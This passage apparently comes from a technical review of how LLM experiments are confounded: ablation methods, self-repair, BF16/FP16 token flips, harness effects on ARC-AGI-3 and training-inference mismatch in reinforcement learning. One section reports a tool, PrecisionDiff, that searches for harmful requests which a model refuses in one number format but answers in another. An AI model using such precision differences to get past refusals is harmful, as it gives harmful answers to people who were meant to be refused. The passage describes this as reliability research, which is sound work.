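Not knowing whether the value was 9 or 11 causes only 1 unit of damage. Zero ablation gives 101 because zero is far from any value the network normally receives. In a real network, the mean is rarely the best constant because later layers are nonlinear. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

They also prove that no replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average damage from inserting the value a. A random replacement does damage equal to the average of g over the values it might take, which can't be lower than the lowest value of g. Any extra damage from the random replacement must be spoofing, because neither replacement contains any information about the prompt. The gradient search only approximates the best constant, and even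 the exact one may cause a little spoofing.

### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson measured the components of GPT-2 small on a task called *indirect object identification*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They compared every method with counterfactual ablation, which here replaces only the names in the sentence with random ones.

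| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least eight-ninths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The order of importance also changed, so a researcher picking the ten most important heads could get a different list under each method. But agreement with the counterfactual ranking doesn't prove accuracy, because a counterfactual value still depends on the prompt and may leak useful information. Matched prompts are also hard to construct for many tasks.

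The choice also affects the study of small circuits thought to produce a behaviour. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely the network still matches the full model when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. This replaces hundreds or thousands of values at once, which leaves a lot of room for spoofing. Li and Janson report much lower loss for circuits under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and their method found circuits that were smaller and closer to the full model than those from earlier methods. A circuit can therefore pass or fail a faithfulness test because of the values researchers insert outside it.

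The ablation that does the least damage isn't always the right one. Suppose a head outputs exactly 10 on every prompt, and later layers fail without it. Mean and optimal ablation both put 10 back, so the head looks unimportant, while zero ablation makes it look essential. The head carries no information about the prompt, which is what optimal ablation measures, but the network depends on its output, which is closer to what zero ablation measures. If a paper reports "importance" without naming the replacement, readers can't tell which of these it means.

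The numerical precision of the measurement also matters. Researchers often score each connection in a network by the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it, and most of these scores are tiny. When Yang and colleagues checked a popular library's scores in FP32, between 19 and 59 per cent of the connections in GPT-2 small and medium had scores that were negative or off by more than 10 per cent. The 1,000 highest-scoring connections were still correct, but in FP16 on GPT-2 medium, only 38 per cent of the top 1,000 were correct.

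### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also do less damage than its usual role would suggest, because other components make up for the loss. Interpretability researchers call this *self-repair*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task with Mary and John, found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over much of the work of supplying the right name when the usual heads are disabled.

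Suppose one head normally raises the logit of "John" by 3. A backup head adds nothing while the first head is working and adds 2 when it isn't.

| | Backup head on | Backup head off |
|---|---|---|
| Usual head on | 3 | 3 |
| Usual head off | 2 | 0 |

Disabling the usual head alone lowers the score by 1, disabling the backup alone doesn't change it, and disabling both lowers it by 3. The extra 2 is the interaction between the heads, and measuring it requires testing all four combinations of the two heads being on or off. Someone who ran only the two single ablations would conclude that the usual head matters slightly and the backup not at all.

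RMSNorm produces some compensation automatically, without a backup head, because it divides the state by its root mean square. If one head writes 3 into the first entry and another writes 4 into the second, the state (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, and the second entry becomes 1.13 after normalisation. Removing the first head leaves (0, 4), which has a root mean square of 2.83, so the second entry becomes 1.41. The second head's contribution after normalisation has grown by a quarter, although its output is unchanged.

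To measure a head's direct contribution, a researcher can disable it while holding later components at their values from the original run. In the example with the backup head, this gives the full 3. But the network would never produce this combination of values by itself, so the risk of spoofing returns. Ordinary ablation gives 1, which correctly measures how much worse the model gets if that head fails.

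Testing for compensation soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

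## Predicting several interventions in advance

One successful ablation is weak evidence when rival explanations predict the same result. Predicting which changes will help, which will do nothing and which will make things worse is a harder test. Du and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama, whose BF16 and FP16 answers matched on 41 of 100 mathematics problems. They ran both formats on one A10G GPU with greedy decoding, one request at a time and up to 256 tokens per answer. They then altered the arithmetic in several ways to see whether the number of matching answers changed.

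Three possible explanations for the other 59 problems predict different patterns:

| Source of the differences | Round the logits to steps of 0.001 | Recompute the final projection in FP32 | Use FP32 in more of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies under 0.001 between tied logits | Agreement rises | Rises | No further change |
| Rounding in the final projection | No change | Rises | No further change |
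| Rounding in earlier layers | No change | Little change | Rises |

Agreement stayed at 41 per cent after the first intervention, rose to 63 after the second and fell to 44 after the third. None of the three explanations predicts that fall, and a test with only one intervention would have missed it.

### When a competitor wins

Let z(v) be the logit of token v on one execution path and z(v) + δ(v) its logit on another. If token a has the highest logit on the first path, token v overtakes it on the second when

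z(v) + δ(v) > z(a) + δ(a)

which rearranges to

δ(v) − δ(a) > z(a) − z(v)

The left side is how much v gains on the leader, and the right side is the gap it started with. The greedy choice changes if at least one token in the vocabulary meets this condition. The earlier example with two tokens is a special case. With three, the winner can come from third place:

| Token | Logit, first path | Shift | Gain on A | Original gap | Logit, second path |
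|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.013 | −0.010 | | | 5.003 |
| B | 5.010 | −0.012 | −0.002 | 0.003 | 4.998 |
| C | 4.990 | +0.015 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 5.005 |

Token B's logit starts just below token A's but falls further behind, while token C's rises from much lower to become the highest. The third-ranked token should rarely move into first place like this in TinyLlama, because a logit typically shifts by about 0.026 between BF16 and FP16, while the median gap between the second and third tokens is about 0.5.

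Experiments can test whether tokens flip because their margins are unusually narrow or because the rounding error is unusually large. They cannot refute the condition itself, since it follows from algebra.

The proof by Du and colleagues also assumes that each path has a single highest logit, so it does not cover the 30 diverging problems with exact BF16 ties. In those problems, any advantage for the other token in FP16 causes a flip. These ties matter for several of the interventions.

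### Similar errors, different margins

The researchers compared the two possible causes by running the model on the same text in both formats and measuring how much the results differed. They measured at the first step where the answers differed, or at a random step if the answers agreed.

| Measurement | Diverging problems | Agreeing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states after the last layer | 1.022 | 1.135 |
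| Distance between the two lists of logits | 4.928 | 5.559 |
| Mean top-two margin | 0.039 | 5.733 |

The errors were no larger where tokens flipped, and they did not push harder towards the runner-up token. The part of the error that affects the top two tokens averaged 0.025 in diverging problems and 0.026 in agreeing ones. An equivalence test with bounds of about ±0.011 confirmed that the two averages were close (p = 0.014).

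The choice of steps guarantees much of the difference in margins, so the difference is less informative than it looks. Flips need narrow margins, while a random step usually has a wide one. A fairer comparison would be to take the step with the narrowest margin in each agreeing answer and examine why it didn't flip. The paper's labels are also inconsistent. One appendix calls 0.039 and 5.733 medians, and another gives means of 0.015 and 3.93, but the gap is at least a hundredfold in every version.

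Du and colleagues also tried to predict which individual steps would flip. They predicted a flip whenever the relative shift between the top two tokens exceeded the margin in either direction, and were right on 88 per cent of steps, against a base rate of 63 per cent. When they took direction into account, accuracy dropped to 57 per cent. This is odd, because the exact condition depends on direction and, when both lists of logits are known, can fail only if there is a tie or a token from outside the top two wins. The reason may be that their formula subtracts the runner-up's shift from the leader's, which reverses the order in the condition.

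### Checks on rival causes

The first rival explanation was run-to-run nondeterminism. Switching PyTorch's deterministic settings on or off was a sound test of this, and it made no difference. BF16 always reproduced its own output exactly, and its agreement with FP16 stayed at 41 per cent.

The second explanation was kernel choice, since NVIDIA's library may use different multiplication kernels for the two formats. Du and colleagues reject this because repeated BF16 runs agree with each other, and because BF16 weights give the same answers under BF16 and FP32 arithmetic on only 42 per cent of problems, close to the original 41 per cent. But a library can use the same kernel every time for one format and a different kernel for another. The FP32 comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, changes both the kernel and the precision, so it can't separate their effects. To do that, they would need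 kernels that add in the same order in every format.

There is better evidence for coarse rounding in how flips vary with precision. TinyLlama's FP16 answers matched its FP32 answers on 90 per cent of problems, while its BF16 answers matched on only 42 per cent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar pattern when they compared solo and batched runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B at the same 32,640 positions in three formats:

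| Format | Smallest non-zero change in the margin | 99.9 per cent of changes were below | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |
| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |

The disturbance was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, matching the difference in rounding, and flips were seven times as common. A difference in kernels could cause flips but wouldn't explain a ratio so close to eight.

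### From rounding logits to widening FP32

The main interventions change only how the software chooses each token from the last hidden state. Most of them use a *gate*, which applies the intervention only when the margin between the top two tokens is below 0.001. This happened on 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of steps.

| Intervention | Identical answers |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Round the logits to multiples of 0.001 | 41% |
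| Recompute the top eight logits in FP32 | 63% |
| Recompute the whole final projection in FP32 | 63% |
| Recompute the whole projection at every step, without a gate | 60% |
| Recompute the last normalisation as well as the projection | 44% |

**Rounding the logits** converts each logit to a whole number of steps and gives ties to the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. Du and colleagues conclude from its failure that the two formats compute different values, rather than nearly equal values that the software compares differently. But their steps of 0.001 were too small to test this. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding to the nearest 0.001 can't merge two different logits, and existing ties remain ties. The result therefore excludes only discrepancies smaller than 0.001. Steps of 0.25, with a gate to match, would have tested the conclusion.

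The researchers also multiplied all the logits by a positive constant, which they predicted would have no effect. Doing so can't change which logit is largest, so this result was certain under every explanation.

Recomputing the top candidates in FP32 was a more demanding test. Its success shows that the precision of the final projection matters. Recomputing two tokens gave the same agreement as recomputing all 32,000, which counts against the idea that tokens with much lower scores often overtake the top one. If they did, correcting only the top two would have missed some of them.

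The gate makes this intervention narrower than its description suggests. BF16 numbers above 0.25 are more than 0.001 apart, so two logits in that range can have a margin below the 0.001 threshold only if they are exactly equal. The gate opened on 30 of the 59 diverging problems, which is also the number that had exact BF16 ties. The repair therefore seems to work mostly by restoring digits that would have broken those ties. This would also explain why any threshold from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked equally well, since BF16 numbers above 2 are at least 0.0156 apart.

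Du and colleagues report that the repair fixed 22 of the 30 problems, which matches the rise from 41 to 63. Because the 22 comes from the same experiment as the rise, it doesn't count as a prediction. The only prediction that could have been made in advance was that the score would rise by at most 30.

Without the gate, both formats recompute the final projection in FP32 at every step, yet 40 per cent of answers still differ, so that projection can't be the only source of divergence.

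This result also conflicts with an estimate in the paper. The researchers calculate the ratio of the error from earlier layers to the error from the projection as roughly

L·α/√d = 22 × 0.05/√2048 ≈ 0.024

where L is the number of layers, α is the size of a typical layer's output relative to the hidden state, and d is the length of the hidden state. They infer that the projection causes about 97.6 per cent of the disturbance. The formula assumes that each layer's error stays in proportion to its output and that errors in the projection have random signs.

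If the estimate were right, an FP32 projection should have removed nearly all the flips. Suppose flips are independent and proportional to the size of the disturbance, as Cooper and colleagues found for small shifts. Agreement of 41 per cent then implies an average of −ln 0.41 = 0.89 flips per answer. Keeping 2.4 per cent of those would leave 0.02 flips per answer and about 98 per cent agreement. The observed agreement of 60 per cent implies 0.51 flips per answer, so more than half of the flips remained. This calculation is rough, but its simplifications can't easily explain so large a gap.

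Du and colleagues attribute the lower agreement without the gate to a "butterfly effect", in which recomputing a safe step changes the rest of the answer. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in mathematics is only three problems, and the figures with and without the gate were 61 and 56 per cent on one set of programming problems and 55 and 54 per cent on another. The gate's saving in time is clearer. Recomputing everything takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary decoding, while the gated version adds less than 4 per cent.

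**Using FP32 more widely.** Recomputing the last normalisation in FP32 as well brought agreement down to 44 per cent. In the tests that extended FP32 beyond the projection, to that normalisation or to the last layer, agreement was between 44 and 52 per cent. So extra FP32 operations don't always help. The error estimate alone doesn't predict a fall of 19 points, because if earlier layers contribute only 2.4 per cent of the disturbance, correcting some of them should do very little. To predict the fall, the researchers also have to include the butterfly effect.

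More FP32 doesn't always make agreement worse, although the paper's abstract describes the prediction that way. Agreement was 88 per cent when all the arithmetic was in FP32 and the weights stayed in 16-bit formats. Mixing precisions partway through a calculation seems to be what lowers agreement.

Of the five predictions that the paper counts as confirmed, the two about rounding and multiplying the logits could hardly have failed. The prediction that two candidates suffice overlaps heavily with the prediction that the full projection does no better. The prediction about wider FP32 was risky, but it needed an extra assumption. Together, the predictions are a good test of whether flips are contests between two close candidates, but a weaker test of where the error comes from.

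### What the appendices record

According to the paper's introduction, the mechanism predicts each outcome "before the experiment is run". The predictions may well have come first, but the appendices contain no dated predictions, registration or earlier version of the analysis to confirm this. They show that the researchers measured the disturbance of 0.026 on the same model and type of problem that they used to test the interventions.

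In another experiment, Du and colleagues expected longer answers to diverge more often, since every token is another chance to flip. But agreement hardly changed on harder mathematics problems, where answers were three to four times as long. It was 44 per cent for TinyLlama and 30 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 41 and 31 per cent on the original problems. Du and colleagues openly report that their expectation was wrong but then describe the result as consistent with their mechanism, which didn't predict either outcome if it is compatible with both more divergence and no change.

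Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did record some predictions in advance. Their intervention acts on the other side of the flip condition, widening the gap instead of shrinking the disturbance. During fine-tuning, they penalised a model whenever its top-two margin fell below a target. They then counted flips between solo and batched runs of each resulting model:

| Target margin | Flips in about 30,000 steps | Median margin where flips occurred | Accuracy |
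|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 197 | 0.125 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 0.125 | 33.1% |

The models have different weights, but each flip count compares two runs with the same weights. Flips became rarer as the target rose, and the remaining ones still happened at narrow margins. The flip condition predicts both results. Because the intervention doesn't change the kernels or number format, these results support the role of the margin independently of the FP32 experiments.

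Before training, the researchers recorded predictions of which of six models would benefit. They divided the largest common disturbance (its 99.9th percentile) by each model's median margin. If the ratio was below 1, they predicted that the training would be most efficient with a target of twice that disturbance. If it was 1 or more, they predicted failure. All six predictions were correct. They calculated that guessing would achieve this about once in 500 tries.

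They then looked for models with ratios between those already tested and found two at exactly 0.67. The rule worked for GPT-Neo-125M and failed for DistilGPT-2, so they withdrew it. Six models were too few to establish a rule for other models, even with predictions recorded in advance.

### Stored weights and arithmetic

Du and colleagues also ran both arms of their experiment entirely in FP32 and got 100 per cent agreement, which they say confirms precision as the root cause. But with FP32 weights and arithmetic in both arms, the experiment runs the same program twice. Two BF16 runs also agree on every problem. The result would have been the same if the original difference had come from kernel choice, stored weights or anything else that depends on the format.

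A more informative experiment separated the format of the stored weights from the format of the arithmetic, as Yuan and colleagues had done in LayerCast. One arm here always stored its weights in BF16 and the other in FP16:

| Arithmetic with BF16 weights | Arithmetic with FP16 weights | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP16 | 41% |
| FP32 | FP16 | 82% |
| FP32 | FP32 | 88% |

In the last line the arithmetic is the same in both arms, so the weights must account for the 12 per cent of answers that still differ. The researchers attribute this to rounding the same original weights into two formats. Their main comparison therefore doesn't hold the weights fixed, which a mechanism ablation must do.

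The effect of the weights is fairly small, however. Changing only the arithmetic to FP32, with the weights left in BF16, changed 58 per cent of answers. Changing both, as in the headline comparison, changed 59 per cent. The separate effects of 58 and 12 per cent add up to more than 59 because many answers are sensitive to both changes.

Du and colleagues calculate from the table that BF16 arithmetic accounts for about 87 per cent of the improvement that FP32 arithmetic can achieve, since (82 − 41)/(88 − 41) = 0.87. That share depends on which arm changes first. If they had moved the FP16 arm to FP32 first, agreement would probably have stayed near 42 per cent, because the BF16 arm would still have been rounding coarsely. Changing the BF16 arm would then have produced nearly all the improvement. The table therefore shows that BF16 arithmetic matters a great deal, but not that it accounts for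 a fixed percentage of the improvement.

### Grafting layers and caches

To locate the source of the flips inside the model, the researchers used *grafts*, a form of activation patching between two execution paths for the same prompt. They took 34 diverging problems where the flip reappeared when both formats reprocessed the text from scratch. In each, they inserted a hidden state from the FP16 run into the BF16 run, let BF16 finish the calculation and checked which token scored highest.

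| Where they inserted the FP16 state | Switched to the FP16 token | Kept the BF16 token |
|---|---|---|
| After the token embedding | 29% | 71% |
| After layers 0 to 20 (average) | 36% | 62% |
| After layer 21, the last | 65% | 26% |
| After the final normalisation | 71% | 21% |

In the remaining cases a third token won. Du and colleagues read the results as evidence that the decisive error arises in the last stages, especially the projection. But a graft after the final normalisation changes only the projection's input and leaves the projection in BF16. The token switched in 24 of the 34 cases, so for most of these flips the difference was already present before the projection. The researchers attribute only 21 per cent of the flips, those where the token didn't switch, to the projection's own arithmetic. This agrees with the ungated experiment and is hard to reconcile with an estimate of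 97.6 per cent.

Early grafts have a weaker effect because every later layer still uses BF16 and so adds new rounding error to the copied state. When the graft is near the end, fewer layers remain to add error.

The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of small disturbances in general. When two logits are almost tied, any small disturbance may change which token is chosen, whether or not it comes from FP16. The researchers could have inserted BF16 states with random errors of the same size. If those switched about 30 per cent of tokens, the results for the embedding and early layers would not be evidence of an effect specific to FP16, though the results for the later layers would still differ from the control.

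Another set of grafts swapped the BF16 and FP16 KV caches on all 59 diverging problems. When the BF16 model used the FP16 cache, 47.5 per cent of tokens switched to the FP16 choice. In the other direction, 35.6 per cent switched to the BF16 choice. Swapping the caches directly is better evidence than the earlier KV-cache study's argument by elimination. It shows that changing the numbers in the cache is sometimes enough to change a token, even when the current step uses the same arithmetic. However, the BF16 model had to convert the FP16 cache to BF16 before using it, which discarded some of the digits being tested.

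It would be wrong to add 71 per cent for the normalisation to 47.5 for the cache. The samples differ, since the layer grafts left out 25 problems where the flip disappeared without the original caches. A graft after the normalisation also carries the effects of every layer before it. But the shares wouldn't add up even with one sample and separate components. Suppose BF16 prefers A by 0.02 in two problems, and three components of the FP16 path each push towards B:

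| | Push from cache | Push from layers | Push from projection | Does any single graft switch the token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Problem 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes, all three do |

The full FP16 path chooses B in both problems. Each of the three grafts works in one of the two problems, so their success rates add up to 150 per cent. If both problems were like the first, the total would be zero. A graft's success rate measures the share of flips that the grafted component can produce by itself, not the component's share of the cause.

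Du and colleagues also applied the final projection to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which token ranked highest at each stage. By layer 20, 90 per cent of the agreeing problems had settled on their eventual token, compared with 39 per cent of the diverging ones. The two formats nearly always gave the same top token until the last layer. Flips therefore seem to occur where the top token doesn't settle until late in the calculation. This is consistent with narrow margins, but it doesn't show which operation causes the flip.

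### Measuring differences without intervening

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, took a different approach to the location question, using a tool called PrecisionDiff to search for prompts that a model refuses in one number format and answers in another. Comparing BF16 with FP16, the tool found such prompts for 68 to 96 per cent of the 50 harmful requests it started from, depending on the model. These are success rates for a deliberate search, so they don't measure how often ordinary prompts get different responses in the two formats.

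They then measured the average difference between the two formats at each layer, at the step that produced the first new token. To find where the difference grew suddenly, they calculated

lift = (difference here − largest earlier difference) / largest earlier difference

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The lift peaked at the first layer, in early attention operations, and at the final normalisation and projection. The first layer has no earlier difference to compare with, so unless the researchers treated it specially, its peak is almost automatic.

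The size of a difference also depends on how many values there are and how large they are. At TinyLlama's final projection, the total distance between BF16 and FP16 rises from 0.915 to 4.641, which Du and colleagues describe as a fivefold amplification. It rises mostly because the projection turns 2,048 numbers into 32,000. The typical difference per number rises only from 0.020 to 0.026, and the error relative to the size of the values roughly halves, from 1.05 to 0.50 per cent.

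A large difference at some layer may have no influence on the token. In TinyLlama, hidden-state differences were about the same whether or not a problem flipped. Wang and colleagues didn't replace any activations or change the precision of individual layers, so their measurements suggest where to intervene but don't establish a cause. As a control, they loaded both copies in the same format and got identical outputs. Like the comparison of FP32 with FP32, this control checks repeatability but can't locate the source of the difference.

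They suggest keeping higher precision in the first layer, parts of early attention, the final normalisation and the projection, but they didn't test this. The nearest test is the FP32 recomputation of the normalisation and projection in TinyLlama, which gave less agreement than recomputing the projection alone. This doesn't refute the advice, because their proposal would apply higher precision throughout a run and to more parts of the model. But it is a reason to test the advice before relying on it.

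### Where the repair stops working

The FP32 projection helped much less with larger batches than in the original set-up. Its benefit fell from 17 percentage points at a batch size of one to 7 points at two and four, and to zero at eight. Du and colleagues had proposed that the repair works when the two paths' hidden states are close enough together. But the relative distance between batch sizes of one and eight (0.0127) was almost the same as between BF16 and FP16 (0.0105). They acknowledge that their criterion can't explain the failure and suggest that the new order of additions creates a third path.

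FP8 gave two very different results. When the researchers put only the final projection in FP8 and compared it with BF16, both arms shared the same earlier layers. The repair recomputed the projection in FP32 on both sides, with a wider gate each time:

| Gate opens when the margin is below | Identical answers |
|---|---|
| No repair | 30% |
| 0.001 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
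| 0.25 | 100% |

If the gate were always open, the two arms would run the same calculation and always agree. But they agreed fully with the gate open on only about 4 per cent of steps. None of the other steps produced a flip, as expected if flips need narrow margins. On Qwen2.5-3B, the widest gate raised agreement from 7 to 63 per cent, so some of its flips probably occurred at wider margins.

When every linear layer used FP8, only 10 per cent of TinyLlama's answers matched those it gave in BF16, and the repair raised this by one point. Widening the gate from 0.1 to 0.25 made no difference. Errors from the earlier layers now reached the projection in only one arm, and recomputing the projection in FP32 couldn't remove them.

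The benefit also varied between models. In the original BF16 and FP16 comparison it was 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 10 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 8 for Mistral-7B, but zero for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose answers differed on every problem with or without the repair. The researchers hypothesise that this depends on how stable a model's training made it at low precision. Results from different GPUs complicate that idea:

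| Model | GPU | Agreement before | Agreement after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | A10G | 41% | 63% | 22 points |
| TinyLlama | L4 | 36% | 57% | 21 points |
| TinyLlama | A100 | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | A10G | 18% | 21% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L4 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | A100 | 20% | 34% | 14 points |

The same Qwen model gains 3 points on one GPU and 20 on another, so training can't explain the difference. Kernels are a plausible cause, but Du and colleagues didn't inspect them. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because their notes are inconsistent about whether the A10G runs used Qwen's chat template. They would need to repeat the comparison with identical token IDs on each GPU to measure how much of the variation is due to the hardware.

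## When inputs cannot be held fixed

Two runs that start from identical token IDs have the same inputs only until the first token flip. After that, each run continues its own text. Du and colleagues call what follows a *cascade* and measure its length as T − t, where t is the step of the first flip and T is the end of the answer. A difference between the runs inside the cascade may come from the execution path, the altered text or both.

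Cascades can change the length of an answer. TinyLlama had 59 diverging problems, and in 24 of them the BF16 and FP16 answers had different lengths. The average gap was 34 tokens and the largest was 236. Some of the other 35 pairs may have equal lengths only because both answers reached the 256-token limit.

Yuan and colleagues let reasoning models generate up to 32,768 tokens. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the 12 set-ups. In FP32 the length didn't vary. Rounding may have changed only one early word, and the rest of the difference may have come from the model's reasoning after that word, so the 9,190 tokens don't measure rounding error.

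### Comparing paths on the same text

We can use the two continuations of "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in" as an illustration, assuming that each word or punctuation mark is one token and that only the first choice is close.

| Step | Path 1 | Path 2, running freely | Path 2's choice after path 1's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Queens | New | New |
| 104 | , | York | , |
| 105 | New | City | New |
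| 106 | York | . | York |

When both paths run freely, all four tokens differ, although rounding directly caused only the first difference. "New York" appears in both answers, but two steps apart, so a position-by-position comparison counts it as a mismatch.

*First-divergence analysis* stops at step 103. Up to that step both paths have the same input text, so the researcher can compare their tokens, margins and probabilities fairly. Yuan and colleagues followed this rule when they measured how much the top token's probability varied between set-ups, leaving out everything after the answers split.

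The method finds at most one flip per answer, so the flip rate per token is the number of flips divided by the number of comparable steps. If one pair of answers first differs at token 10, another first differs at token 50, and a third matches for all 100 tokens, there are two flips in 160 comparable steps, or 1.25 per cent per token. Averaging the two flip positions gives 30, or a rate of 3.3 per cent, which is too high because it ignores the pair that never diverged.

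*Teacher forcing* feeds both paths the same text at every step, regardless of what each would have generated. In the last column of the table, path 2 ranks "New" highest at step 103, but the researcher feeds it "Queens" anyway and has it predict what comes next. This gives one flip in four steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used teacher forcing when they ran the fixed passages through their model.

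*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a case in which a server running Qwen3-8B in BF16 wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and a training program with the same weights then scored those tokens. After "The problem states", the training program's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break, at 56 per cent. At most other positions the two programs' numbers were almost identical. If the training program had generated the text itself, it would have started a new line there, and the two texts would have diverged.

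Teacher forcing can itself introduce a difference. Software usually scores a finished text in a single pass, whereas generation adds one token at a time. Lorup's KV-cache experiment showed that this difference alone can change a token. To measure the original path, the researcher has to force the tokens one by one, with the same cache software and batch size.

The source of the text also matters, because text from path 1 puts both paths in situations that path 1 tends to reach. The test is therefore worth repeating with text from path 2.

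Neither method shows how much a flip matters to the whole answer. To find out, the researcher can insert "New" at step 103 on path 1 and let path 1 continue generating from there. If it reproduces path 2's entire answer, that one token was enough to cause every later difference. If it doesn't, the execution path must have changed something else later.

### Agents and their tools

An *agent* is a model that works in steps. It issues a command, such as a web search or a move in a game, and the result becomes part of its next input. Engineers call the software around the model a *harness*. If y(k) is the model's output at step k and o(k) is the result that comes back, the next input is

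p(k+1) = C(p(1), y(1), o(1), …, y(k), o(k))

where C is the harness's rule for keeping, cutting or summarising the history. Inputs can now differ between runs for two more reasons: the outside world may return a different result, or the harness may apply a different rule.

A researcher can record the results of an agent's commands in one run and replay them in another, but only while the agent issues the same commands. If the agent opens a file it didn't open in the first run, the recording has no result to return. A deterministic simulation avoids this problem because it can return a result for any command, and the result is always the same for the same command and history.

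ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such simulations, made up of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports results from September 2026 under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

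| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from runs with different effort settings as well as different harnesses. When effort is the same, the gap between harnesses is 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 45.1 points at the high setting.

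The two harnesses in this comparison give the model different text to read, so its outputs would differ even if the hardware never rounded a number. The comparison varies p and leaves open whether e matters, so it is not a mechanism ablation, even at equal effort. It is still a useful ablation of context management, and the effect is far larger than any rounding effect on accuracy in the experiments above.

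The comparison also changes two settings at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes both for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

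OpenAI says each setting helped but doesn't publish a score with only one of them on. Separating their effects would take four runs, one for each combination. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra point the same way.

ARC Prize's table is a factorial design, with harness and effort as the factors. Raising the effort from low to max added 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 in the Adapter. Some of that interaction may be a ceiling effect, since the Adapter scores were already near the maximum. In the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't explain this result.

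Ignoring the harness can also distort comparisons between models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent. TNW had published the comparison too. Astra's score came from the Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now identifies both harnesses.

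A researcher could test an agent's execution path by saving the exact input at every step of one run, sending each saved input to both paths, and comparing the next action. This is teacher forcing with actions in place of tokens. Outsiders can't do it properly with the Provider Adapter because part of the input is hidden reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see, so they can't check that two inputs are the same. If a model writes the summaries during compaction, one token flip in a summary could also change every input after it.

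### When the differences reach the weights

In reinforcement learning, both the text and the weights can diverge. A model writes answers, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For speed, most systems use two engines. A server such as vLLM generates the answers, and a training engine such as FSDP, a PyTorch tool for training across many GPUs, recomputes their probabilities and updates the weights.

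The engines use different kernels, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. Researchers call this *training-inference mismatch*. For one token a, it is

δ = log π(a) − log μ(a)

where μ is the sampling engine's probability and π is the training engine's. Measuring δ is another use of teacher forcing, because the trainer scores tokens that the sampler chose.

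The basic update rule assumes that the answers were drawn from π, but they come from μ. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each answer's contribution by π/μ. For a whole answer, that ratio is e raised to the sum of its tokens' δ values, so small errors matter much more when they mostly have the same sign. If δ is 0.001 at each of 4,000 tokens, the ratio is e⁴, or about 55. If the signs are random instead, the sum is typically around 0.06 in size and the ratio stays within about 6 per cent of 1.

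After a single update, two training runs that started out identical have different weights. They then generate different answers, which lead to different updates. Comparing whole runs can still show that the engines affect training, but not how much of a later difference comes directly from the kernels.

Thinking Machines Lab compared three runs on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and answers of up to 4,096 tokens:

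| Run | KL divergence between the engines | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Spikes around step 318 | Collapses |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Steady |
| Bitwise identical engines | 0 | Steady |

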